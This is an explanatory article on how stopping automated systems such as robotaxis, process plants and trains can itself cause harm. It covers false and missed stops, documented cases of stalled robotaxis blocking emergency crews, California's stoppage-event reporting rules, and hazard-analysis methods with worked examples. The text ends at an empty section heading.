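# When stopping an automated system causes harm: stalled robotaxis, tripped plants and halted services

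## What a stop does and why it is not always safe

A *stop* is any event in which an automated system ceases its task, whether a person orders it, a protective device triggers it or it happens by accident. Engineers build stop functions into nearly every automated system that can hurt someone, from lathes and chemical plants to trains and driverless cars. Most of these functions are based on the idea that a machine at rest can do no further harm.

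Stopping is safe for much machinery. A machine tool whose motor has no power cannot catch an operator's hand, and the ILO Encyclopaedia gives cutting the power to a motor as an example of putting equipment into a safe state. A train stopped at a red signal is safer than one that continues into an occupied section of track. Railway engineers rely on this, so they make red easier to obtain than green. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, describes a signalling system in which two controllers must both send power before the lamp turns green, but either one alone can cancel the green.

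Other systems become unsafe when they stop. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. A patient who depends on a ventilator is in danger as soon as the machine stops. If a car stops in a traffic lane, other drivers may hit it and an ambulance may be unable to pass. Lundteigen lists typical safe states for several systems: an oil and gas facility shuts down, but an aircraft flies on to an airport, a ship drops anchor or heads for port on reduced power, and a nuclear plant keeps its cooling water running. Some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction is complete, because an interruption could let it go out of control.

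### The five stages of a stop

A stop takes time, and harm can come from any part of it. It has five stages.

1. The *trigger* is the condition or command that starts the stop, such as a pressure above a limit, a lost signal or a hand on a button. An oversensitive trigger halts the system when there is no danger, and a sluggish one lets it run on into an accident.
2. The *transition* is the passage from normal work to the state in which the system comes to rest. A remotely driven car that brakes at full force when its radio link drops can cause a rear-end crash, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out. Several of them had earlier simulated such a car braking in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it, and they judged the manoeuvre unsafe under their assumptions.
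3. The *fallback state* is the condition a system moves to when it cannot go on normally: parked, idling, under manual control or giving a reduced service. It does harm through what it blocks or withholds, for as long as it lasts.
4. *Clearance* means removing the stopped system from where it does harm, or getting it going again. Slow clearance prolongs the harm, and the work often falls on people who have something more urgent to do. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, describe how overriding a driverless car takes remote staff or a manual procedure, which costs time and gives *first responders* (police, firefighters and ambulance crews) extra coordination to handle.
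5. *Restart* is the return to normal work. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides on industrial safety systems, list a raised risk of hazardous events during start-up, along with excessive stress on components during both shutdown and start-up.

Improving one stage of a stop can make another worse. A car that brakes at once has a short transition but comes to rest in whatever lane it is in. Driving on to a lay-by gives it a better resting place but lengthens the transition, during which it may have to drive with a damaged sensor. An assessment of a stop function therefore needs to cover both the transition and the resting place.

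### False stops and missed stops

A *false stop* is a stop that begins when no danger requires it, as when a flame detector reacts to the sun's reflection and shuts down a plant. Process engineers usually call this a spurious trip. A *trip* is an automatic protective stop in a process plant or a power grid. A *missed stop* is a failure to stop when danger requires it, as when pressure in a pipeline passes its limit and the shutdown valve stays open.

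The two errors differ in more than direction. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, sets them out as a subtraction, working from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The risk reduction that a safety function achieves in practice is

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)

where δR(max) is the reduction from a function that never failed, δR(l) is the part lost when the function does not act, and δR(c) is the risk it adds when it acts at the wrong time, under the wrong conditions or in the wrong way. A missed stop belongs to δR(l), and it lets through a danger that already existed. A false stop belongs to δR(c), and any danger it brings is new, since without the stop function it would not have arisen at all.

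Standard terminology can hide that second quantity. IEC 61508 classifies a false stop as a "safe failure" because it is presumed to leave the equipment in its safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand report this classification but note that it does not fit an airbag that fires while the car is moving, or a valve that closes without cause on the outlet of a production separator (a vessel that separates the fluids from an oil well). A designer who relies on the label will set δR(c) to zero in cases where it is not zero.

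*Fail-safe* equipment enters its safe state when certain faults occur. For example, a fail-safe shutdown valve may have a spring that closes it when power is lost. No equipment is fail-safe against every fault. Fail-safe design also makes false stops more likely, as Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen (2016) observe in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*. A valve that closes whenever power fails will close even when there is no hazard that requires a shutdown.

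A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault, perhaps at reduced capacity. An example is a car engine in limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) finds the term in wide use with several meanings. It reserves the term for systems that lose no performance, and calls the limp-home engine *fail-degraded*. That distinction is useful for specifying a component, but the wider sense is more useful for judging stops, where the main concern is whether the task continues. In power engineering, the related term *ride-through* means staying connected and working through a short disturbance instead of tripping, as when a generator stays on the grid during a brief dip in voltage.

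In a *common-cause stop*, one cause stops many systems at once. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 case in which about ten robotaxis (driverless taxis) stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets. Duplicate equipment gives little protection when the duplicates all depend on whatever failed. If all the valves in a plant share one compressed-air supply and close when they lose air pressure, a single leak can close them all.

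### When a fallback state is a safe state

Stolte and colleagues define a *safe state* as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", such as a lathe with its motor off and its spindle at rest. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it never falls to zero, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Functional Safety* that authorities, companies or society at large set the criteria, depending on the sector. A "fallback state" describes what a system does after a stop, and calling that state safe is a judgement about the risk that remains. The same driverless car, parked with its hazard lights flashing, may be in a safe state in a lay-by but an unsafe one across the doors of a fire station.

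In their taxonomy, Stolte and colleagues give a system an operability value o(f) for any combination of faults f. The value is 1 if the system performs its task in a safe state, 0 if it has stopped performing its task and is in a safe state, and −1 otherwise. A system that stops exactly as specified can still score −1 if the remaining risk is above the threshold, and in their terms it is then *fail-unsafe*.

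Their example of electronic steering shows why the safety of a stop depends on more than the part that stopped. Two motors turn the wheels. One develops a fault and stops exerting torque, which is a well-defined and harmless state for that motor. If the other motor can supply all the torque required, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If it cannot supply even that much, the car can no longer be steered safely, even though the faulty motor itself failed safely. The same reasoning applies to the traffic around the car, since other road users have to adapt to a vehicle that has pulled over, and some of them may not be able to.

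Analysts partly choose how widely to look for harm. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, counts only injury and damage to health as harm, while IEC 61508 also includes damage to property and the environment. Neither definition excludes harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late, but an analyst who considers only the vehicle and what it might hit will miss it. Fowler avoids this omission by defining the system more broadly. IEC 61508 analysis starts from the "equipment under control", the thing whose hazards need reducing, and he argues that this term can cover the flow of traffic along a road. Treating traffic as the equipment makes a stalled car a hazard within the system under study.

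Sometimes no single state is safe in every situation. An airbag's safe state is release, which is appropriate in a crash but dangerous during normal driving. For such cases, Lundteigen advises choosing the state that is safe in the most critical operating mode. The risk in the other modes remains, and somebody still has to estimate it and decide whether it is acceptable.

### Faults, excess caution and malice

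Unwanted stops come from faults, excess caution or malice. Faults are the most familiar cause, such as a broken sensor, a dead power supply or a crashed program. Excess caution stops equipment that has nothing wrong with it. For example, a flame detector may correctly detect a welder's torch and shut down a plant when nobody wanted it to. Tandon and colleagues describe robotaxis in Austin, Texas, that pulled over as a safety measure during severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, some of them near a ramp. In a malicious stop, someone deliberately presses an emergency button when there is no emergency, covers a sensor or sends a forged command.

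A machine often cannot distinguish between these origins when it stops. The spring-loaded valve closes whenever it loses its control signal, whether a wire has corroded, a controller has withdrawn the signal over a doubtful reading, or an intruder has cut the cable. In each case, the only change at the valve is the loss of current. Investigators may establish the cause later, but by then the valve has been shut for hours. A designer therefore cannot count on having separate fallbacks for breakdowns and attacks, and has to find a single fallback state that is tolerable whatever caused the stop.

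The possibility of a deliberate attack makes that requirement stricter. Faults occur more or less at random, so engineers can estimate their rates and average the consequences over all the places and times a system operates, but an attacker chooses the place and time. A fallback state that is harmless at nearly every junction and disastrous at one may pass a test based on averages, but it will fail against someone who knows which junction to choose. Whether a fault or an attack caused the stop matters again at restart. Resuming work is reasonable after a technician has replaced a broken sensor, but after an intrusion it may give the intruder control of the system again.

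### The danger of a system that is hard to stop

The quickest ways to make a system stop less often are to raise the threshold, remove triggers, or require several sensors or controllers to agree, but each makes missed stops more likely. For example, requiring two controllers to agree before a plant shuts down keeps one faulty controller from halting production, but it also lets one dead controller prevent a shutdown that the plant needs. For safety, Lundteigen therefore prefers to let either controller shut the plant down alone.

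Frequent false stops can also be dangerous, though. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that they can make people lose confidence in a safety system, which gives operators a motive to bypass its trips. Lundteigen also cautions that a stricter reliability requirement does not always improve safety, because a system built to the highest of the standard's four levels may halt production more often, with adverse side effects. The same text describes false stops as a consequence of putting safety ahead of production. That is fair where a stop costs only money, but where a stop can injure someone, a preference for stopping has to be justified because both stopping and continuing carry safety risks.

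The solution is to make each stop less harmful, rather than to make stops rarer regardless of the consequences. A gentler transition, a better place to stop or faster clearance reduces the damage from a false stop without delaying a necessary one. Adjusting the trigger usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

### The terms used for driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles test this approach in public. Most of the terms used to describe them come from J3016, a standard by the engineering society SAE International. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. Its *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as particular streets, weather or times of day. A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped condition that a user or the system brings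 the vehicle to when a trip cannot or should not continue, and a *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the movement that takes it there.

In *remote assistance*, staff at a distance answer a driverless vehicle's requests for help or suggest what it should do, while the vehicle continues to drive itself. In *remote driving*, a distant person steers and brakes in real time. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain, where a remote operator guides it through. Halfway along, the radio link degrades. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the automated system is not designed for these surroundings, so neither can carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still bring itself to an adequate stop without the link.

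That remedy deals with the transition but not with what happens around the car once it has stopped. Tandon and colleagues trace this problem to an assumption in the usual design of these vehicles, which treats safety mainly as avoiding collisions. The assumption is that less motion means less risk and that the surroundings will adapt to a stationary car. The paper's evidence against it comes from news reports, hearings and public records, which show that such stops have obstructed traffic and emergency crews, but not how often.

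## What stalled robotaxis have done to traffic and emergency crews

Much of the early public record comes from San Francisco, where Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, both began running driverless cars in 2022. By 2023 the city's transport agency was complaining of repeated unplanned stops in travel lanes, which held up cars, buses, light rail and streetcars. Rail vehicles cannot steer round an obstacle, so one stalled car can hold up a whole line. The cars that stalled in North Beach in 2023 were clustered together and cut off access to part of the neighbourhood.

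### The fire department's reports

On 7 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless passenger services in the state, held a conference on what the cars were doing to first responders. City officials brought a set of slides, the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). They put the number of incidents reported to the city since driverless operation began at almost 600. The fire department alone had logged about 50 written reports of interference in 2023, which it sorted into five categories:

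- stopped cars that obstructed travel to an emergency;
- stopped cars that obstructed the way into or out of a fire station;
- moving cars that touched, or nearly touched, personnel or equipment;
- moving cars that intruded into a fire department operation;
- moving cars that behaved unpredictably near a response zone.

The figure of 50 therefore includes more than stalls, and the city did not break it down by category. The mixture also makes the problem harder to fix, because a car that stops more readily near flashing lights may intrude on fewer emergency scenes but may block more fire engines on their way to one.

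City records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours. Officials argued that even the short ones mattered, because a fire can double in size in a minute and a heart attack destroys muscle for as long as it goes untreated. These are good reasons to expect harm from a delay, but the slides don't connect any of the 50 reports with a patient's death or a larger fire.

The city also had a motive to collect complaints, because it wanted the commission to hold back both companies' expansion. But it had no access to the companies' logs, and it thought the 600 incidents were probably a fraction of the true number. The commission still authorised Waymo's commercial driverless service that month. On 16 August the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA, 2023) led two other city bodies in a motion asking the commission to suspend the authorisation. SFMTA also complained that the commission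 had evidence of incidents reported by the public and city workers, but neither investigated them nor limited the service.

### Stalls since 2025

Waymo's cars account for most of the later American cases. In August 2025 one of them reached slow traffic around a roadside fire on Interstate 280 in Redwood City, south of San Francisco, and could not get past even with remote assistance. A California Highway Patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a second-hand Italian summary, reports at least six times over several months when police or firefighters had to move a stuck Waymo. Waymo declined to give a total.

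Some robotaxis stall in conditions that would trap any driver. After the San Francisco fireworks on 4 July 2026, crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures trapped around a dozen Waymos. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, some stood so long that their batteries ran flat, and tow trucks had to take cars away. A car with a flat battery is harder to clear because neither the automated system nor a remote adviser can move it. Nobody reported an injury.

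On 17 November 2026, a Waymo got stuck on trolley tracks in central San Diego with the crossing gates down and the warning lights flashing. It reversed through a gate arm to get clear, which was better than staying on the tracks. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in an incident registry, reports a damaged barrier but no collision with a train.

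A Waymo also obstructed an ambulance crew heading to a fatal shooting in Austin, and a power cut in December 2025 stalled many Waymos across San Francisco.

### What a list of incidents can establish

Tandon and colleagues collected cases like these in a table of 11 rows, dated from 2022 to 2026. They labelled each row as a failure of perception, planning, control or a combination of these, and suggested an improvement. They attributed the North Beach stall to a control failure, for instance, and recommended that a failing car pull over to a safe place before it stops.

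The table is a useful catalogue of ways a stop can go wrong, but its rows are not comparable. One covers a single car that San Francisco police pulled over for driving at night without headlights, and another covers all the "repeated" lane stops that the city complained of. Five of the eleven rows come from one California State Assembly hearing in April 2024. The row on a blocked fire engine concerns a food delivery robot in Hollywood, not a car. At least two rows describe vehicles that kept moving when they should have stopped, including one that drove away from police officers. The paper cites the North Beach case as a court case, but its source is San Francisco's application for the CPUC to reconsider Cruise's permit, a document written by an opponent of the company.

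Tandon and colleagues call their table a small and incomplete sample but hope it is representative of the problems these cars have with people. Nobody can check whether it is, because they give no rule for choosing the cases. A dramatic case near a shooting is far more likely to reach a newspaper than a car that blocks a side street for five minutes.

Even a complete collection of press reports would not give a rate. The number of incidents that become public, N, is roughly a product of three quantities:

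N = M × r × p

The number of publicly reported obstructive stops, N, equals M × r × p, where M is the number of miles the fleet drives, r is the number of obstructive stops per mile, and p is the share of those stops that somebody reports publicly. Only r measures how well the cars perform. N could double because the cars got worse, the fleet drove twice as far, or journalists took more interest.

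M has grown. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, an unofficial compilation of the files Waymo submits in California, shows 3.9 million requested trips in the last quarter of 2025, 40 per cent more than in the quarter before. Growth can also change r, because a new city brings situations that are new to the software. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes this pattern as the company expands to 15 American cities.

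### How California counts a stop

Crash reports leave out most stalls, so they can't provide a better count. A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report a collision if it caused injury or property damage and the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it. The order does not require them to report a car that blocks a fire station for ten minutes without hitting anything.

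In May 2023, the CPUC's staff proposed that companies report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, objected. They pointed out that state rules require cars to have this fallback and that its use does not always signal a problem. They offered to report only cases in which someone had to go out and retrieve the car. San Francisco was willing to go further than the staff and thought a record of every call for remote assistance could be helpful.

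The CPUC's 2024 *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* gave the commission its own measure, the *stoppage event*. This occurs when a car operating under a commission permit stops, cannot proceed without outside assistance, and stays there for a set time. Stopping at a red light, for other road users or for passengers does not count by itself. Assistance includes advice from a remote worker and visits by company staff or a police officer.

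The CPUC requires events of 30 seconds or more to be counted in monthly fleet figures, such as the average and median time to resolve a stop. Events of two minutes or more also need an individual report. Waymo's later filings use "stoppage event" only for events of two minutes or more, and the term has that meaning here unless the 30-second threshold is given.

The individual reports contain the information most important for judging harm. For each event, a company must state whether the car blocked a travel lane, bicycle lane, crossing, intersection or public transport vehicle. It must also state whether the car obstructed a fire station or first responders using lights and sirens, and whether someone had to go to the car. Companies began collecting the data in January 2025. For the first three months they had to report every two-minute stop, even if the car didn't need help, so comparisons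 over time should start in April 2025.

The definition still misses some harmful stops. A car that holds up an ambulance for 90 seconds produces no individual report, though by the fire department's reasoning that is long enough for a fire to double in size. A car that blocks a lane for three minutes and then drives off unaided does not count either. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session instead defined "vehicle immobilization", which covered only stops in an active traffic lane and had a threshold of 180 seconds, unless the state's motor vehicle department chose a shorter one. This definition would exclude harmless waits at the kerb but miss even more short obstructions.

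In a filing of 30 January, Waymo (2026) argued that the commission's measure counts too many events, and that nobody can be certain remote assistance was necessary in every case without an expert review of each one. Its cars sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm a decision. Such a car may have been able to proceed safely alone, but the measure counts it the same way as a stuck car. Waymo added that some events arise from ordinary traffic, such as a congested merge or a queue behind another stationary vehicle.

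According to the filing, Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. during the December 2025 power cut. The car resumed driving on its own in more than 96 per cent of them, so fewer than 64 ended in manual retrieval. Waymo said the total did not indicate its effect on traffic because it included stops unrelated to dark traffic lights.

Waymo's objection is partly valid for the total, but much less so for how long each car stopped and where. A stationary car delays the ambulance behind it by the same two minutes whether the car needed advice or merely waited for it. Counting only events that blocked a lane, a station entrance or an emergency route would exclude many of the harmless cases without anyone having to judge whether the help was necessary.

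The public cannot make that count. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo's lawyer declined to say how many cars had stalled and cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company voluntarily released the number, but it still claimed that the fleet stoppage data in its quarterly reports was confidential. The commission had left the general question of confidentiality open in 2024. Robotaxi Tracker reports 7.1 collisions and 13.0 complaints per 100,000 trips for the last quarter of 2025, but it has no stoppage rate. The commission should be able to calculate one, because companies also report their mileage and trips.

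### The federal letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, administrator of the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, wrote publicly to the developers of driverless systems. The agency had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders" over several months (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency", a vehicle safety term for a design that falls short even though no part of it has broken. He also rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

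The letter is good evidence of how seriously the regulator takes the problem, but weaker evidence of how large the problem is, because it contains no count, rate or list of cases. Like the fire department's categories, it also combines cars that stop in the way with cars that fail to stop. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's briefing, that the letter names no company and sets no performance standard. Morrison asked developers to present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement against those who did not address significant safety concerns.

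On 30 July, as that deadline arrived, NHTSA announced its first revision of federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017. It opened a public docket for comments on topics including remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders. The same package allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, so the number of vehicles that might get in the way will grow while the guidance is still being prepared. In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how the cars support responders and would impose civil penalties on companies that do not comply. Fischer reads the bill as an attempt to turn the letter's informal pressure into law.

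### How crashes can fall while obstruction rises

Waymo usually answers criticism of its cars with its crash record. The company reports that its driverless cars have fewer crashes that cause serious injury, and fewer that involve pedestrians or cyclists, than human drivers do over the same distance in the same cities. In a submission to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo concludes that its system is already making roads safer where it operates.

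These comparisons are much stronger evidence than a list of incidents, because they give rates and compare them with those of human drivers. But the company produces them itself, and its published benchmarks are for surface streets, so they do not settle how the cars perform on freeways. On 17 November 2026 California ordered Waymo off its freeways as an "imminent hazard", after what the company called encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company then suspended freeway driving nationwide, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

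Raw crash counts, like raw incident counts, are misleading because they don't account for fleet size. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, but Waymo was adding cars throughout that period. More than 80 per cent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury.

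In 82 of those 186 crashes, or 44 per cent, the Waymo was stationary. Other drivers can hit a stopped car, but this proportion does not show that stalls cause crashes, since a car waiting at a red light is stationary too. A stop can also injure someone directly. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot at four miles an hour and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* treats fault in the case as mixed or unclear. The same review includes two crashes that involved no contact with the Waymo, one of them a rear-end collision two vehicles behind it.

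Cases like these appear in crash records because something hit something. The typical obstruction involves no collision, so a company's report of fewer crashes and a fire chief's report of more blocked engines can both be true. The same design choice can produce both results. A car that stops and requests help whenever its software is uncertain will avoid some collisions that a less cautious driver would have had, but it will also spend more time stopped where a human driver would have moved on. This protects its passengers and the people it might have struck, but it delays bus passengers, other drivers and patients waiting for an ambulance. Crash rates don't measure those delays.

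The 1,593 stoppage events on one day in December 2025 were about six times the 266 collisions that Robotaxi Tracker gives for Waymo's California service in that whole quarter. The day was exceptional and most of the stops were probably trivial, so the ratio doesn't measure relative harm. A proper comparison would need to include how long each stop blocked a road, who was waiting behind it and how the delay affected them. It would also need a figure for human drivers, who double-park, break down and block ambulances too, but the commission collects stoppage events only from driverless services.

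## Analysing a stop as a hazard before deployment

San Francisco's fire department reported the harms of stopped robotaxis after the cars were on the street. A designer can find many of these harms before deployment by treating a stop as a hazard and analysing it in every situation where the system will operate.

### The procedure

1. List the operating situations. For a robotaxi these include a parking bay, a single-lane street, a tram track, a level crossing and the road outside a fire station, each of them by day, at night and during a power cut.
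2. In each situation, suppose that the system stops now. The cause doesn't matter at this step, because a false stop can happen anywhere.
3. Estimate how long it takes until harm begins. On a level crossing, that is the time until the next train.
4. Write down who is exposed, including people who never come near the machine, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.
5. Write down who can take over or move the system, and how long they need to do it.
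6. Rank the situations.

The ranking should start by comparing steps 3 and 5. Suppose a car stalls on a crossing four minutes before a train is due. If a remote worker can move it within two minutes, the arrangement may be adequate. If someone has to drive 20 minutes to reach it, the train will arrive first, so the designer has to prevent the car from stopping there. Situations in which harm begins before help arrives belong at the top. Within each group, the order depends on how bad the harm would be and how often the situation occurs.

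Two established methods make these steps more systematic. One is better at finding harmful stops and the other at ranking them.

### Finding harmful stop commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a four-step process. Analysts first agree on which losses are unacceptable and which hazards could lead to them. Second, they model the system as a hierarchy of controllers that give commands to whatever is below them. Third, they look for commands that would be unsafe. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about.

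*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The invented examples below apply them to a robotaxi's stop command.

| The stop command is | Example | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| given in the wrong context | A shadow confuses a camera and the car halts across a fire station's doors | People at the fire |
| withheld | The car drives on after losing a vital sensor | Passengers and pedestrians |
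| given too early or too late | The car halts on a tram track when it could have stopped short of it | Tram passengers |
| ended too soon or kept up too long | The car sets off while firefighters are laying hoses, or waits in a lane long after they have gone | Firefighters, or the drivers behind |

Analysts then turn each hazard round to get a safety constraint, such as "the car must not remain stationary across a fire station's doors".

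STPA's main advantage for this purpose is that it covers accidents in which no component failed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) attributes many modern safety problems to unsafe interactions between components that function correctly. An example would be a car that stops for flashing lights, as designed, and so blocks a fire engine.

STPA does not rank the unsafe control actions it identifies, though. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a way to rank them, using electric vertical take-off aircraft as its case study.

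### Rating the risk of a "safe halt"

*Hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), the method in the car safety standard ISO 26262, rates each hazard in each scenario. Analysts score severity from S0 to S3, exposure (how often the scenario arises) from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3. A high controllability score means the people involved can do little to avoid the harm.

The three scores determine an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level*, from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous development. If none of the scores is zero, the level follows from their sum:

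S + E + C = 7 → A, 8 → B, 9 → C, 10 → D

A lower sum, or a zero in any score, gives "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough.

Companies rarely publish these analyses. An exception is the work of Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. The vehicle protects mobile roadworks on German motorways by following a work vehicle along the hard shoulder at up to 12 km/h, with nobody on board. Its fallback is a mode called Safe Halt, in which it stands still. The team treated Safe Halt as a function that can itself go wrong, with these results:

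| What happens | S | E | C | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Halt engages at up to 90 km/h while a person is driving the vehicle to a site | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Safe Halt engages without cause on an acceleration or deceleration lane | 2 | 4 | 0 | QM |
| Safe Halt fails to engage when the vehicle exceeds its limits | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Safe Halt engages but does not hold the vehicle still | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
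| The vehicle loses its radio link and halts on the hard shoulder | 0 | 0 | 0 | QM |
| The vehicle stays in Safe Halt when a person tries to switch to manual driving | 0 | 0 | 0 | QM |

A false stop at speed and a missed stop on the hard shoulder both received level B, whereas the practice described earlier classifies every false stop as a "safe failure".

The rating in the first row depends on how hard the vehicle brakes. Safe Halt slows it at 4 m/s². The team assumed a driver 35 metres behind who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If both vehicles start at 90 km/h, the gap never falls below 21 metres. A driver less than about 14 metres behind would hit the vehicle, and the team noted that tailgating is common on German motorways. For unintended maximum braking in the same convoy, they raised controllability to C3 and the level to C, so the gentler transition lowered the rating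 by a full level.

In the second row, the level depends heavily on the controllability score. A halt on an acceleration lane could cause a rear-end collision with severe injuries, and the vehicle passes such lanes on every deployment. The team scored controllability as C0 because drivers leaving the motorway are already braking or ready to brake, and those joining it are usually travelling at moderate speed. But a joining driver may be looking over one shoulder for a gap in the traffic. A score of C1 would have given level A, and C2 would have given level B. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that their severity and controllability scores rest purely on expert opinion, and that relying on experts alone may lead to missed scenarios.

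ISO 26262 also limits hazards to those caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so a robotaxi's overly cautious stop may not qualify if the system is working as designed. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) combines STPA with the standard because STPA also finds causes that involve no failure.

### The people who have to wait

Most of the hazards that the motorway vehicle's team rated would injure somebody outside the vehicle, such as a driver in the next lane. The common criticism that designers leave out the risk they pass on to others is therefore only partly true of this analysis. But the table covers only harm from collisions and leaves out harm to people who are kept waiting.

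The clearest case is the last row of the table, where the vehicle won't switch to manual driving. Nobody can drive it away, so clearance has failed. The team entered "No Hazard" because the vehicle is still at a standstill. That may be right on a hard shoulder, with a warning device switched on and a work crew about 90 metres ahead, but it would be wrong for a robotaxi in a narrow street.

The SAE definition of a minimal risk condition, as quoted by Brettin and colleagues, encourages the omission because the condition's stated purpose is to "reduce the risk of a crash".

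The scoring system can account for harm to the patient in the ambulance. Analysts might score a blocked ambulance as S3, because the patient may die, C3, because the patient can do nothing about it, and E2, the score the motorway team gave to obstacles that appear about once a week. The sum is 8, which gives level B, the same as a Safe Halt that fails to engage. If ambulance drivers can usually find a way round, a score of C2 would lower the level to A, but the analysis would still not treat the standstill as harmless.

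Whether anyone makes that entry depends on who takes part in the analysis. The motorway project included vehicle and parts manufacturers, two universities, a road authority and a federal highway institute, but no emergency service. STPA has the same weakness, because it begins with losses that the "relevant stakeholders" consider unacceptable. A robotaxi company should ask the fire, ambulance and public transport services which losses they consider unacceptable before it scores anything. It should also recheck every "no hazard" entry, assuming the stop lasts an hour.

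### Estimating how often a fleet blocks emergency vehicles

A rough calculation can show whether these delays matter. All the inputs are invented. A fleet has 1,000 vehicles, each running 20 hours a day. One long stop occurs per 2,000 vehicle-hours, and 5 per cent of long stops block a route that emergency vehicles use. Clearing a stopped vehicle takes 10 minutes, and one emergency vehicle uses each such route every 4 hours.

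- The fleet runs 1,000 × 20 × 365 = 7.3 million vehicle-hours a year.
- At one long stop per 2,000 vehicle-hours, that gives 3,650 long stops.
- Five per cent of them, about 183, are on emergency routes.
- The chance that an emergency vehicle arrives during a 10-minute stop is about 10 ÷ 240, or 1 in 24.
- The expected number of blocked emergency vehicles is 182.5 ÷ 24, or about 7.6 a year.

An emergency vehicle that arrives at a random moment during a 10-minute stop waits 5 minutes on average, so the total delay is about 38 minutes a year. Halving each input has these effects:

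| Change | Blocked vehicles a year | Total delay a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 38 minutes |
| 500 vehicles | 3.8 | 19 minutes |
| 10 hours a day | 3.8 | 19 minutes |
| One long stop per 4,000 vehicle-hours | 3.8 | 19 minutes |
| 2.5 per cent on emergency routes | 3.8 | 19 minutes |
| One emergency vehicle every 8 hours | 3.8 | 19 minutes |
| 5 minutes to clear | 3.8 | 9.5 minutes |

Faster clearance reduces both the number of vehicles blocked and the wait for those that still are. An average clearance time can therefore be misleading. If nine stops in ten last 5 minutes and the tenth lasts 55, the average is still 10 minutes and the number of blocked vehicles is the same as if every stop lasted 10 minutes, but the total delay rises to about two hours.

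The calculation assumes that emergency vehicles can't get past or take another road, which makes the estimate too high. It also assumes that stops and emergencies are unrelated, which may make the estimate too low, since flashing lights and closed roads can cause these cars to stop.

In a disaster, most of the assumptions fail together. Suppose that a power cut stops 100 of the cars at once, 5 of them on emergency routes. Staff can't reach them all at once, so each takes two hours to clear, and an emergency vehicle now reaches each of those 5 every 30 minutes. Each of the 5 cars blocks four emergency vehicles. That makes 20 in one evening, more than the ordinary rate would produce in two and a half years. One blocked road may also be the detour for another. Designers should calculate the disaster case separately, because an annual average would hide it.

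### What the law requires

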